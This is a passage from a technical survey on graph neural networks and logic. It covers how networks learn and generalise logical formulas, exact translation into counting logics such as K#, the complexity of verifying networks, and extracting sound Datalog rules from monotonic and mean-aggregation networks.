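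Another test is to find every node v in a knowledge graph to which a given node u has a certain relation. If the network marks u, whether a rule holds between u and v becomes a property of v alone. In *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several networks on synthetic data generated by such rules, measuring how often each ranked the correct node first.

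NBFNet, a network that marks u, reached 100% on five kinds of rule that it can express, including chains of three and four relations. It reached only 54.1% on a rule that requires two paths from u to v to pass through the same first node. Local message passing cannot check this rule because it cannot determine whether two paths meet. Yu and colleagues added an aggregate over the nodes on the paths between u and v, and proved that the new network can express the rule. The new network scored 69.9%, so training used only part of the added expressive power.

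An older method, EL-GNN, instead gives fixed labels to nodes with many outgoing edges. It scored 75.7% on this rule, 21.6 points above NBFNet. But when the test graphs had different labels from the training graphs, its lead shrank to 2.7 points because it had learned to rely on particular labels.

### Which examples determine a formula

No experiment can test a network on every graph, but for some architectures a finite set of examples is enough to guarantee a correct answer on all of them. With two colours, a local network with two layers and maximum aggregation can distinguish at most 2,048 cases, as calculated in the previous section, and a modal formula of depth two can distinguish no more. If the network correctly classifies a training set that contains a node for each case that can occur, it captures the formula. For networks that count up to two, the bound is about seven billion, so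 collecting every case is impractical.

For sum networks, no finite set of examples is enough to determine the formula. For any finite training set for "red with at least two blue neighbours", one of the one-layer networks from the beginning, with large enough weights, classifies every example correctly but makes mistakes on other inputs. To learn the formula, training must therefore favour the right weights for some reason other than the examples, such as a penalty on large weights.

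Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove a general theorem of this kind. They assume that one can define a distance between inputs, each a graph with a chosen node, such that nearby inputs have similar outputs. For every radius r, a finite set of examples must come within r of every possible input. Let f be the trained network and f* the target function. For any input x and the nearest example xᵢ,

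|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| + |f*(xᵢ) − f*(x)|

A penalty on the weights keeps the first term small by limiting how quickly the network's output can change. The middle term is small if the training error is small, and the last term is small if the target also changes slowly. If the architecture can approximate the target under this penalty, a finite training set is then enough to guarantee a small error on graphs of every size.

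The theorem covers networks that aggregate by maximum, minimum, mean or a normalised sum, but not by a plain sum if nodes can have any number of neighbours. A single sum layer can compute the number of neighbours, which takes infinitely many values that differ by at least 1. Inputs with different values must therefore be at least some fixed distance apart, so no finite set of examples comes close to all of them. Sum networks may still be able to learn, because the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. But it gives no guarantee for them, and most of the constructions for graded modal logic and FOC2 use sums.

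A continuous mean network may fail to learn a formula because no such network can compute it. As the previous section explained, these networks cannot even output 1 when some neighbour is blue and 0 otherwise.

A suitable training set can be hard to find even when one exists, but Wittig and colleagues construct one for shortest paths. The task is to compute each node's distance from a marked node in a graph whose edges have lengths, using paths of at most K edges. For a network with K layers and minimum aggregation, K + 1 training graphs are enough, each a simple path. If the training loss, including the penalty, is close enough to its minimum, the network is approximately right on all graphs. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent gets that close. In experiments with two and three layers, gradient descent worked well, and the error did not grow as the test graphs increased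 from 64 to 1,024 nodes.

### Larger graphs in practice

Other studies of graph size use tasks without a known formula. *GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on synthetic graphs with 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 700. Accuracy fell by only about 2% when the task was to assign each node to its community, a group of nodes with similar connections. On the task of counting the triangles in the whole graph, GIN did well on graphs of the training size but failed on larger ones. GIN cannot count triangles exactly, since it gives the same output for a pair of triangles and a six-cycle. Its good scores must have depended on regularities in the smaller graphs that did not hold in the larger ones.

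Including some larger graphs in the training data can help. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) generated synthetic graphs twice as large as the originals and added them to the training set. An additional 1% of such graphs consistently reduced the error when the training and test sizes differed most. The benefit varied across three real datasets, and accuracy hardly changed on one of them. Shifting too much of the training to large graphs made the networks worse on small ones. For sum networks, larger training graphs may only increase the graph size at which errors begin.

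### Real data

Readout did not improve results when Barceló and colleagues tested it on classifying proteins in a benchmark of protein interaction networks. Local networks reached an F1 score of 97.5 and readout networks 95.4. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the network finds.) A lack of expressive power cannot explain the lower score, because a readout network can compute everything a local network can by giving the readout a weight of zero.

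In Chen and Wang's experiments, adding a readout to local sum networks left accuracy at 91.7% on AIFB, but raised it from 76.5% to 85.3% on MUTAG and from 85.0% to 94.8% on Brain-10. Readout can therefore help on real data, but these results do not show that the networks learned FOC2 formulas, because nobody knows whether a formula determines the labels.

More expressive networks can also fit accidental features of the training data more easily. *Graph Representational Learning* (2025) compared networks on synthetic graphs whose labels depended on the number of cycles. Networks that received cycle counts as additional input generalised best because the counts were relevant to the labels, while more expressive networks tended to overfit.

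Even when a network has learned a formula well, it is unlikely to agree with the formula on every graph. *On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) attributes this to approximations in learning, and gives it as one reason to study how hard it is to count the graphs that a network classifies as true. It is also unclear which formulas are easy to learn. Nesting depth mattered in the 2020 experiments, but Fournier and Turán (2025) say in *A Game for Counting Logic Formula Size* that work is still ongoing on how learning depends on the formula, its size and the class of graphs.

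## Translating a network exactly into a formula

A trained network computes some property of nodes even if it does not match the formula that produced its training labels, and one can look for a formula that describes this property exactly.

### What it means for a formula to match a network

A formula is *sound* for a network if the network returns true wherever the formula holds, and *complete* if the formula holds wherever the network returns true. A formula is *equivalent* to a network if the network captures it, which makes the formula both sound and complete. *Fidelity*, a weaker measure, is the share of inputs in a given dataset on which the formula and the network agree.

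Take the one-layer network from the first section in which redness counts for 10 and the bias is −11. It returns true at a red node with at least two blue neighbours and at any node with at least twelve. Three formulas compare with it as follows:

| Formula | Sound | Complete | Fidelity on graphs with at most 12 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue | yes | no | 100% |
| ◇≥2 Blue | no | yes | depends on the dataset |
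| (Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue) ∨ ◇≥12 Blue | yes | yes | 100% |

The next section looks for rules that are sound, and the one after it for formulas with high fidelity.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, define when a neural network of any kind encodes a set of logical statements. They use a mapping that assigns a meaning, such as truth values, to the network's states. The network encodes the statements if the combined meanings of the states it settles into are exactly the statements' models, the assignments of truth values that make them true.

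An introductory example has the rules "A", "if A then C" and "if B then C". The network has a neuron for each letter and a hidden neuron h. Each neuron has the value 0 or 1, and all of them update simultaneously. Biases set A to 1 and B to 0. The hidden neuron becomes 1 if A or B was 1 before the update, and C becomes 1 if h was 1 before it.

| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
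| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network ends with A and C true and B false. Logic programming gives the same answer, because it treats a statement as true only if it can be derived from the rules.

C has the wrong value after the first update, but the framework allows a fixed number of updates before anyone interprets the state. It also does not require hidden neurons to have a meaning. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that their definitions require only a set of states and a function that updates them, so the definitions also apply to graph neural networks. For the network built earlier for Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Blue, the state consists of the vectors of all nodes, the visible part is the last coordinate, and the answer is ready after five layers. Two of its hidden coordinates contradict each other after the first layer, yet the network implements the formula. A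 trained network may also implement a formula even if none of its hidden coordinates corresponds to a part of that formula.

### A logic with linear inequalities

The theorem of Barceló and colleagues gives no procedure for finding the formula, and many networks compute properties outside first-order logic. An exact translation therefore needs a logic that can do arithmetic. Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, define one called *K#*. It has formulas φ, which are true or false at a node, and expressions ξ, which have a whole number as their value at a node:

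φ ::= Col | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ξ ≥ 0

ξ ::= c | 1_φ | #φ | ξ + ξ | c × ξ

Here c is any whole number, possibly negative. The expression #φ is the number of neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1_φ is 1 if the current node satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. Other comparisons are abbreviations. Since ◇≥N φ is the same as #φ ≥ N, K# contains all of graded modal logic. It also contains #Red ≥ #Blue, which no first-order formula can express. Their main example is a network that recommends people who have a musician among their friends and at most one tuba player for every three friends:

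(#Musician ≥ 1) ∧ (#⊤ ≥ 3 × #TubaPlayer)

The translation covers local networks with sum aggregation and clipped ReLU in which all weights and biases are whole numbers. The final function must take a weighted sum of the last vector's coordinates, also with whole-number weights, and compare it with 1. Every coordinate is then a truth value, because clipped ReLU turns every whole number into 0 or 1.

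One can therefore write a formula for each coordinate, layer by layer. For the starting vectors, the formulas φ(0, k) are the colours. If φ(i−1, k) describes coordinate k after layer i − 1, then coordinate j after layer i is 1 exactly when

Σₖ C(k, j) × 1_φ(i−1, k) + Σₖ A(k, j) × #φ(i−1, k) + bⱼ ≥ 1

where C, A and b are the weights of layer i. This formula, φ(i, j), is the layer's own calculation with formulas in place of numbers. The final function becomes one more inequality of the same kind.

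### A two-layer example

Take a network on red and blue nodes whose first layer computes two coordinates and whose second layer computes one:

- p = σ( s_red − s_blue )
- q = σ( 2h_red + s_blue − 3 )
- output = σ( h_q + s_p − 2s_q − 1 )

As before, h is the node's own value and s the sum over its neighbours. The translation gives these formulas:

- P: #Red − #Blue ≥ 1
- Q: 2 × 1_Red + #Blue − 3 ≥ 1
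- Output: 1_Q + #P − 2 × #Q − 1 ≥ 1

P means "more red than blue neighbours" and is outside first-order logic. Q simplifies to a graded modal formula, (Red ∧ ◇≥2 Blue) ∨ ◇≥4 Blue. On the four-node graph from the first section, in which a and d are red and b and c are blue, the network computes:

| Node | Neighbours | p | q | Second layer before σ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 0 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
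| b | a, c | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| c | a, b, d | 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 | 0 |
| d | c | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

The output is true only at a. There P holds at one neighbour, Q holds at a itself, and Q holds at no neighbour.

### Keeping the formula small

The output formula mentions Q twice, once for the node itself and once for its neighbours. In general, each formula mentions every formula of the previous layer up to twice, so a formula written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with three layers, each with 64 input and 64 output coordinates, the full formula for a single coordinate of the last layer could mention colours 128³ times, about two million.

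Nunn and colleagues avoid this by storing each subformula once and referring to it wherever it occurs. The three layers then need 3 × 64 = 192 inequalities with at most 128 counting terms each, or at most 24,576 in total. Each term corresponds to one entry of the matrices C and A, so the formula is about as large as the network. A computer can produce it in polynomial time.

The formula stays this compact only when the weights are whole numbers, which training does not normally produce. Schwarzentruber extends the translation to fractions with a common denominator M. After t layers, a coordinate can take any of the values 0, 1/M^t, 2/M^t, …, 1, and the formula must treat each of them separately. For weights with two decimal places, M is 100, so a coordinate has up to 10,001 possible values after two layers. The formula's size can therefore grow exponentially with the number of digits in the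 weights. Schwarzentruber lists as an open question whether a convenient logic can avoid this growth.

### Proving things about a network

Once a network is a formula, logical methods can answer questions about its behaviour on all graphs. Let N be the K# formula for the network and φ a formula that someone wants to compare with it. Nunn and colleagues reduce four questions to whether a formula is *satisfiable*, meaning that it holds at some node of some graph:

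| Question | Formula to test | The answer is yes if the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Is φ equivalent to the network? | ¬(N ↔ φ) | unsatisfiable |
| Is φ complete for the network? | N ∧ ¬φ | unsatisfiable |
| Is φ sound for the network? | φ ∧ ¬N | unsatisfiable |
| Can the network return true where φ holds? | N ∧ φ | satisfiable |

The last question shows whether the network can ever accept a forbidden input, if φ describes what is forbidden. Suppose that the two-layer network should return true only at red nodes. It does so on the four-node graph, but N ∧ ¬Red is satisfiable, for example at the blue node x in this graph:

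```
   red   red     red   red
     \   /         \   /
      blue          blue
          \        /
           x (blue)
```

Each of x's neighbours has two red neighbours and one blue one, so P holds at both and Q at neither. Q also fails at x. The second layer therefore computes 0 + 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 at x, and the network returns true.

Such a test can take a lot of computation, because satisfiability in K# and the four questions are all PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the input, though it may take exponential time. It is PSPACE-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. Satisfiability in ordinary modal logic is already PSPACE-complete, so adding arithmetic doesn't put the problem in a harder class.

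To prove the upper bound, Nunn and colleagues remove two features of K#. They first introduce a new colour for each shared subformula and require that the colour hold exactly where the subformula does. They then replace each 1_φ with a count, by giving a node one extra neighbour of a special colour exactly when φ holds at that node. The remaining logic is part of a modal logic for which Demri and Lugiez had proved the bound in 2010.

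*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) gives an algorithm that also handles fractional weights and avoids writing out the long formula. If a local network with clipped ReLU returns true at any node of any graph, it also returns true at the root of a tree no deeper than its number of layers. A node of this tree may need exponentially many children, but only polynomially many kinds of children. The algorithm guesses the kinds and how often each occurs, then checks one kind at a time, reusing the memory so that it never stores the whole tree. For a fixed number of layers, deciding whether such a network returns true at any node of any graph is NP-complete, like the satisfiability of propositional formulas.

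These classifications describe the worst case. Nunn and colleagues point out that other practical verification problems are also in PSPACE and that heuristics may help, but they leave a tool for K# to future work.

### Presburger quantifiers

*Presburger arithmetic* is the theory of whole numbers with addition and comparison but without multiplication of variables. An algorithm can decide whether any statement in it is true. Benedikt and colleagues combine it with a two-variable modal logic by means of *Presburger quantifiers*, which compare a weighted sum of counts with a number:

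λ₁ · #y[ ε₁(x, y) ∧ φ₁(y) ] + … + λₖ · #y[ εₖ(x, y) ∧ φₖ(y) ] ≥ δ

The weights λ and the number δ are whole numbers. Each condition ε(x, y) is E(x, y), E(y, x) or ⊤, so a term can count successors, predecessors or all nodes. A single formula can express that x has more red successors than there are blue nodes in the whole graph. Without the condition ⊤, the logic is local. According to Schwarzentruber, K# has the same expressive power as a logic of this kind but can probably express some properties with shorter formulas.

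The match with networks is exact:

*The logic with Presburger quantifiers expresses precisely the classifiers that sum networks with a readout, rational weights and eventually constant activation functions compute. Its local part matches local networks of the same kind.*

An eventually constant function, such as clipped ReLU, is one that becomes constant in both directions. The theorem covers all classifiers, not only first-order ones. It therefore gives a matching logic for readout networks with clipped ReLU, but it does not determine which first-order properties they compute.

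A network can be translated into a formula because only finitely many vectors can occur after each layer, even over all graphs. If the earlier values and the weights have a common denominator, the new sums are multiples of a fixed fraction, and only finitely many of these multiples lie between the two points beyond which the activation is constant. The translation then has one formula for each possible vector. This finiteness argument fails for irrational weights, because a layer that computes σ(√2·s − t) from two counts s and t can produce infinitely many values between 0 and 1. In the other direction, from formula to network, the recipe for graded modal formulas still works, with the numbers λ as additional weights.

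An earlier example showed that local networks can compute more with ordinary ReLU than with clipped ReLU. Benedikt and colleagues give another example, the property "as many two-step paths lead from x to green nodes as to blue nodes". Suppose x has two successors, one with m green successors and the other with n blue ones. With an eventually constant activation, the vectors of the two successors stop changing once m and n are large enough, so the network can't determine whether m = n. A ReLU network can pass m and n on to x and compare them there.

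### When no algorithm can answer

This ability to pass on large numbers also makes it harder to reason about the network. The table shows how difficult it is to decide whether a given sum network ever returns true. In the middle column, the graphs are directed and a node aggregates only over its successors:

| Network | Successors only | Undirected graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Local, clipped ReLU | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
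| Local, other eventually constant activations | decidable | decidable |
| Local, ReLU | NEXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| Readout, clipped ReLU | left open by Benedikt and colleagues | undecidable |
| Readout, ReLU | undecidable | undecidable |

NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every network. The results also apply to deciding whether two networks are equivalent.

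The undecidability proofs use Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. No algorithm can decide this in general. For any system of such equations, Benedikt and colleagues construct a network that returns true on some graph exactly when the system has a solution. The sizes of node sets represent the unknowns, and checking a product is the difficult part.

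With ReLU, a local network can multiply by sending a number from a node to its neighbours and adding up the copies they send back. Suppose a node v has four neighbours, three of them red, and none of the four has any neighbour other than v. The first layer computes the number 3 at v, the second passes it to each of the four neighbours, and the third adds up the four copies at v, which gives 4 × 3 = 12. If nodes receive numbers only from their successors, v can't send its count to its successors and get it back.

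A network with clipped ReLU cannot store the number 3, but with a readout it can check a product that the edges represent. For 2 × 3 = 6, the sets X, Y and Z have two, three and six nodes. The network checks that every node in X has as many successors in Z as Y has nodes, which requires the readout, and that every node in Z has exactly one predecessor in X. Counting the edges from X to Z in two ways then shows that Z has 2 × 3 nodes.

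Benedikt and colleagues show that no decidable logic can capture networks with piecewise linear activations, so a formula for a ReLU network can exist only in a logic where satisfiability is undecidable. One such logic is FO+C, which Grohe uses in his upper bound for sum networks. Its counting terms stand for quantities such as "the number of red neighbours of x". A translation into FO+C helps to compare expressive power, but it provides no general method for verifying a network because, as Benedikt and colleagues point out, FO+C is undecidable.

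In the NEXPTIME case, Benedikt and colleagues use a formula that describes possible vectors instead of graphs. Schwarzentruber presents it in an extension of Presburger arithmetic with a *star* operator. If a formula describes a set of vectors, its starred version describes all sums of finitely many vectors from that set. The formula for layer t describes the sequences of vectors a node can have after layers 0 to t. It applies the star to the formula for layer t − 1 to get every possible sum over a node's successors, however many there are. The same star must contain the vectors of all layers, because otherwise a node could have different successors in different layers. Schwarzentruber lists a "neat" modal logic for ReLU networks as another open question.

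### Networks with limited precision

All these results assume exact arithmetic, so they need not hold for a program that rounds. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) avoids this problem by studying *quantised* networks, which store each number in a fixed number of bits.

The logic has expressions for constants, input features, sums, multiples, the activation function and aggregation over neighbours. An atomic formula compares an expression with a number. A network can be translated by copying its calculation into these expressions, and the result has polynomial size if shared expressions appear only once. The method works for ReLU and every other activation function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial space.

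A typical question is whether a bot-detection network gives a score of at least 0.6 to every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute. The method searches for a counterexample. It starts by requiring one node to have at least 100 messages a minute and a score below 0.6, then works backwards through the calculation. If a sum must equal k, it guesses two numbers that add up to k, which is possible because there are only finitely many numbers to try. If an aggregate must equal k, it guesses how many neighbours the node has and what each contributes, and creates those neighbours. A branch of the search fails when it requires two different values for the same feature.

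The problem is PSPACE-complete, even for networks with ReLU activations. Sälzer and colleagues implemented a prototype in Python. They mainly present the case where the number of neighbours per node is limited, which is natural in chemistry, and treat the general case separately.

Limited precision also makes verification decidable for networks with readout, but the complexity is much higher. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) proves an upper bound of NEXPTIME for finding a counterexample. The proof considers all complete sets of subformulas that can hold together at a node, then determines how many nodes of each kind a graph needs. The paper also considers searching only for counterexamples with a limited number of nodes. If this search finds none, a larger counterexample may still exist. Experiments with a prototype showed that verification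 is hard even with this limit.

### Long formulas and short ones

An exact formula with 24,576 terms does little to explain the network. Its inequalities contain the same numbers as the weight matrices, and its subformulas mean no more to a reader than the coordinates they describe. Even the output formula of the two-layer example is hard to put into words. The translation changes what a computer can prove about the network, but a person who cannot understand the weights will not understand the formula either.

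Some networks have short formulas. If we translate the network built for Red ∧ ¬◇≥2 Blue back into K# and simplify, we recover the original formula. For a trained network, the exact translation is more useful for checking a short formula than for finding one. Nunn and colleagues suggest using another method to find a readable candidate, then testing whether it is equivalent to the network. If it is, the candidate describes the network completely and reliably, however it was found.

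A short candidate may not exist in FOC2. A local network that captures an FOC2 formula also captures a graded modal one, so it is enough to look for a graded modal formula. For a one-layer network with a single coordinate and one colour per node, whether such a formula exists depends only on the signs of the neighbour weights. If no two weights have opposite signs, as in Q from the two-layer example, large enough counts all have the same effect, and a graded modal formula exists. If one weight is positive and another negative, as in P, the network compares two counts however large they are, and no first-order formula matches it.

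If a one-layer network has several coordinates, such comparisons can cancel out. For instance, "more red than blue neighbours, or at least as many blue as red" is always true. For whole-number weights and clipped ReLU, an algorithm can still decide whether there is a number N such that replacing counts of at least N with other counts of at least N never changes the answer. This is decidable because the condition can be stated in Presburger arithmetic.

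For a network with more layers, one can list all graded modal formulas in order of length and test each for equivalence with the network. If a matching formula exists, this search finds a shortest one. If none exists, the search never ends unless one knows a limit on the formula's length. The search works for local networks with whole-number weights and clipped ReLU, but not for readout networks on undirected graphs, because no algorithm can decide equivalence for all of them.

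## Extracting rules that are guaranteed to hold of the network

One can look for individual rules that are short and provably sound instead of translating a whole network. A rule is sound if, on every graph, the network predicts everything the rule derives. The rules do not have to account for all of the network's predictions.

Most of this work concerns knowledge graphs and uses *Datalog*, a language of if-then rules without negation. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, give an example from a book recommender:

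Author(x, y) ∧ Author(x, z) ∧ Likes(y) → Recommend(z)

The rule recommends z if x wrote both y and z and the user likes y. The rule's body is the part before the arrow, and its head is the part after it. The variables y and z may stand for the same book unless the body also contains y ≠ z. In a knowledge graph, a node may have several colours or none, edges have directions, and a node's neighbours are the nodes its edges lead to. The network has one output coordinate for each property it predicts.

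### Testing a rule on a small graph

A network that uses ReLU with sums or maxima and has no negative entries in its matrices is monotonic, even if some biases are negative. Adding a fact to the graph either gives a node another colour, which changes an input from 0 to 1, or gives a node another neighbour. Neither change can lower any value in a monotonic network, so the network keeps all its earlier predictions and may add new ones.

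This gives a test for soundness. Any graph in which a rule's body holds contains a copy of that body. If the network predicts the head when it receives only the body as its input, it also predicts the head in the larger graph. For example, take a one-layer network that returns true when the following number is at least 1:

ReLU( 0.5 × [1 if x is red, otherwise 0] + 0.3 × [number of blue neighbours of x] )

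The candidate rule is

Red(x) ∧ E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ Blue(z) → True(x)

If y and z are different nodes, the network computes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 and returns true. But if they are the same node, x has only one blue neighbour, and the network computes 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and returns false. The rule is therefore not sound, but adding y ≠ z to the body makes it sound. For sum networks, the test needs one small graph for each permitted way of merging variables. With maximum aggregation, merging nodes cannot lower any value, so a single graph in which all variables stand for different nodes is enough.

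### From single rules to equivalent programs

Tena Cucala and colleagues used this test to obtain a complete set of rules for any maximum network with non-negative weights. The number of layers limits how deep a rule's body needs to be, and the dimensions of the network limit how much it needs to branch. This leaves finitely many candidate rules, and the complete set consists of those that pass the test. Applying these rules once to any knowledge graph derives the same facts as the network. In experiments on completing knowledge graphs, the networks were competitive with DRUM and AnyBURL, two systems that learn rules.

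Finitely many rules are enough to describe a sum network, even though any number of neighbours can contribute to a prediction. Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*. For each layer, they compute a *capacity*, a number of neighbours beyond which more cannot change the final answer. In the example, each blue neighbour adds 0.3 and the threshold is 1, so the capacity is 1/0.3 rounded up, which is 4. Two rules then describe the network completely. It returns true at red nodes with at least two blue neighbours and at any node with at least four blue neighbours.

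In a network with several layers, the calculation also needs the smallest positive value a neighbour can have. There may be infinitely many possible values, but because the weights are non-negative, an algorithm can find it by listing them in increasing order. The later theorem of Wałęga and Cuenca Grau guarantees that such networks have a matching formula without negation, and this method computes the rules from the weights.

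It does so only in principle, however, and the 2023 paper leaves a practical procedure to future work. The main obstacle is the number of candidate rules. Even for a two-layer maximum network with one relation, two colours and vectors of length two, the paper bounds the number of possible rule bodies at 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion. In practice, one can test short rules first and skip any rule that only adds conditions to a sound one.

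### Ordinary sum networks often have no sound rules

Training normally produces negative weights as well. Suppose each green neighbour in the example subtracts 0.001. A red node with five blue neighbours reaches 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, but 1,001 green neighbours lower this to 0.999, and the network returns false. However many blue neighbours a rule requires, enough green ones can cancel them. Datalog cannot express "x has no green neighbours", so no Datalog rule is sound for this network.

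Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, turn this into a general test. For a two-layer network, they give x a new neighbour b and attach many identical nodes to b. The values at b grow with the number of attached nodes. If their total effect on one of x's output coordinates is negative, attaching enough nodes pushes that coordinate below the threshold. They call such a coordinate unbounded and prove that no sound Datalog rule predicts it. In every experiment with ordinary training, all output coordinates were unbounded.

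These experiments involved predicting missing edges. To turn this into a task about nodes, the researchers added a node for each pair of things that occur together in a fact, and gave it a colour for each relation that holds between them. Some datasets contain facts derived by known rules, so one can check whether those rules are sound for the trained network. One dataset based on WordNet, a database of English words, used rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y). Ordinary networks reached 99.66% accuracy on it but had no sound rules. When the researchers set negative weights to zero after every training step, accuracy was 99.67%, and 98% of the rules used to create the dataset were sound.

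Forbidding negative weights has a high cost when the data contains exceptions. Another WordNet dataset also used rules with negation, of the form "if R(x, y) holds and y has no S-edge, then T(x, y)". In intermediate versions of the training, the researchers set weights close to zero to exactly zero until the values of enough output coordinates could no longer fall when facts were added:

| Training | Accuracy | Negation-free rules from the dataset that are sound |
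|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% |
| Some output coordinates can never fall | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% can never fall | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% can never fall | 69.6% | 30% |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% |

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is doubtful evidence that a network has learned the underlying rules. But a rule counts as unsound if it has a single counterexample, even one with thousands of additional edges. The network with 99.66% accuracy may still follow the rules on almost every realistic graph. The result shows only that it is not guaranteed to follow them on all graphs.

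### Rules for networks with scoring functions

If pairs are encoded as nodes, the network can only predict an edge between things that already occur together in some fact. Many systems instead compute a vector for each node and apply a scoring function to two vectors to decide whether to predict an edge. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the soundness test to these systems, provided that the score never falls when the values in the vectors rise. This requirement reduced performance slightly in some cases and improved it in others.

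Their theorems also show that some plausible rules can be sound only if much cruder ones are too. For example, if the rule "if x works for z and z is located in y, then x works in y" is sound for a maximum network, then a more general rule must also be sound, such as "if x works for something and something is located in y, then x works in y". The network computes the vectors of x and y separately, so it cannot check that the employer and the thing located in y are the same. The popular scoring function DistMult adds another constraint because it gives an edge the same score in both directions. If a system that uses it predicts that x advises y, it must also predict that y advises x.

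### Why mean aggregation allows only simple rules

With mean aggregation, a new neighbour can lower a node's value even if all weights are non-negative. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies mean-aggregation networks with non-negative weights, so averaging is the only reason that adding a fact can remove a prediction.

They first show that an equivalent set of rules may not exist. For example, a one-layer network might ignore the node's own colour, compute the proportion of the node's neighbours that are blue, and return true if that proportion is at least 0.5. First-order logic cannot express "at least half of the neighbours are blue", just as it cannot express "more than half", so no finite set of first-order rules is equivalent to the network.

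One can still look for sound rules. Morris and Horrocks consider all rules whose bodies combine colours with "and", "or" and "at least N neighbours satisfy …", for any number of relations and to any depth. This is graded modal logic without negation, and adding facts to a graph can never make such a body false. Their theorem assumes continuous activation functions and a network that returns true when its output is at least some threshold:

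*If a rule of this kind is sound for a mean network with non-negative weights, then finitely many simple sound rules together derive everything it derives. The body of a simple rule may only list colours of x and relations in which x has at least one neighbour.*

For example, suppose this rule is sound: "if at least three of x's friends are red or blue, and x has a colleague with a green friend, then return true". Then the simple rule "if x has a friend and a colleague, then return true" is also sound.

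Like the earlier proof about ◇□ Blue, this one makes one neighbour's share of an average arbitrarily small. Suppose that "if x has a blue neighbour, then return true" is sound for a network with threshold 0.5, but that a node whose only neighbour is colourless gets 0.3. For a node with one blue neighbour and m colourless ones, the output must be at least 0.5 for every m because the rule is sound, yet it approaches 0.3 as m grows. A node with a single colourless neighbour must therefore get at least 0.5, and "if x has a neighbour, then return true" is sound. Repeating the argument simplifies every condition on neighbours. If the body of a rule is a disjunction, each of its parts becomes a separate rule.

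The theorem would fail if the network returned true only for outputs strictly above the threshold. Such a network can capture "x has a blue neighbour" by testing whether an average is positive, as before, because a colourless neighbour alone does not make the average positive.

### One graph for each rule

Morris and Horrocks can test each simple rule on a single graph. This graph contains a node x, which has the colours listed in the rule's body, and one colourless node b, which is x's neighbour in every relation listed there. The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts the rule's head at x.

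This works because b has no colours or neighbours, so its values are the lowest any node can have. If the body holds at a node in another graph, that node has at least the listed colours and at least one neighbour in each listed relation. Each neighbour's values are at least as high as b's, so their average is too, however many neighbours there are. The output is therefore at least as high as in the test graph.

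The following rule comes from their experiments on LUBM, a benchmark about universities:

*If someone takes x and someone teaches x, then x is a course.*

Suppose that the first layer of a network uses its bias to give every node the value 1. The second layer averages these values over the people who take x and, separately, over the people who teach x. It multiplies the averages by 0.3 and 0.4 and adds the results, and the network predicts "course" if the total is at least 0.6. An empty average counts as 0. The test gives:

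| Body of the rule | Output at x | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| someone takes x and someone teaches x | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
| someone takes x | 0.3 | no |
| someone teaches x | 0.4 | no |
| empty | 0 | no |

In the first test, b is both the student and the teacher. Using two separate nodes would make no difference, because both would have the same values as b.

The number of candidate rules is easy to calculate. With δ colours and r relations, there are δ + r possible conditions, and each is either in the body or not. This gives 2^(δ+r) bodies. Each body can have any of the δ colours as its head, so the total is

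δ × 2^(δ+r)

On the WordNet datasets, the nodes for pairs have 11 possible colours, one for each relation, and the encoding uses four kinds of edges. This gives 11 × 2¹⁵ = 360,448 rules, and Morris and Horrocks checked all of them. The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of relations, so checking every rule is impossible for data with many relations. On FB237v1, a benchmark with far more relations, they checked only rules with at most one condition.

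### Results on benchmarks

Morris and Horrocks trained two-layer mean networks five times on each dataset, with and without negative weights. The last column gives the average number of simple sound rules found in the networks without negative weights, leaving out rules that a shorter one makes redundant:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
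| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| WordNet with rules R(x, y) → S(x, y) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 |
| WordNet with rules R(x, y) → R(y, x) | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
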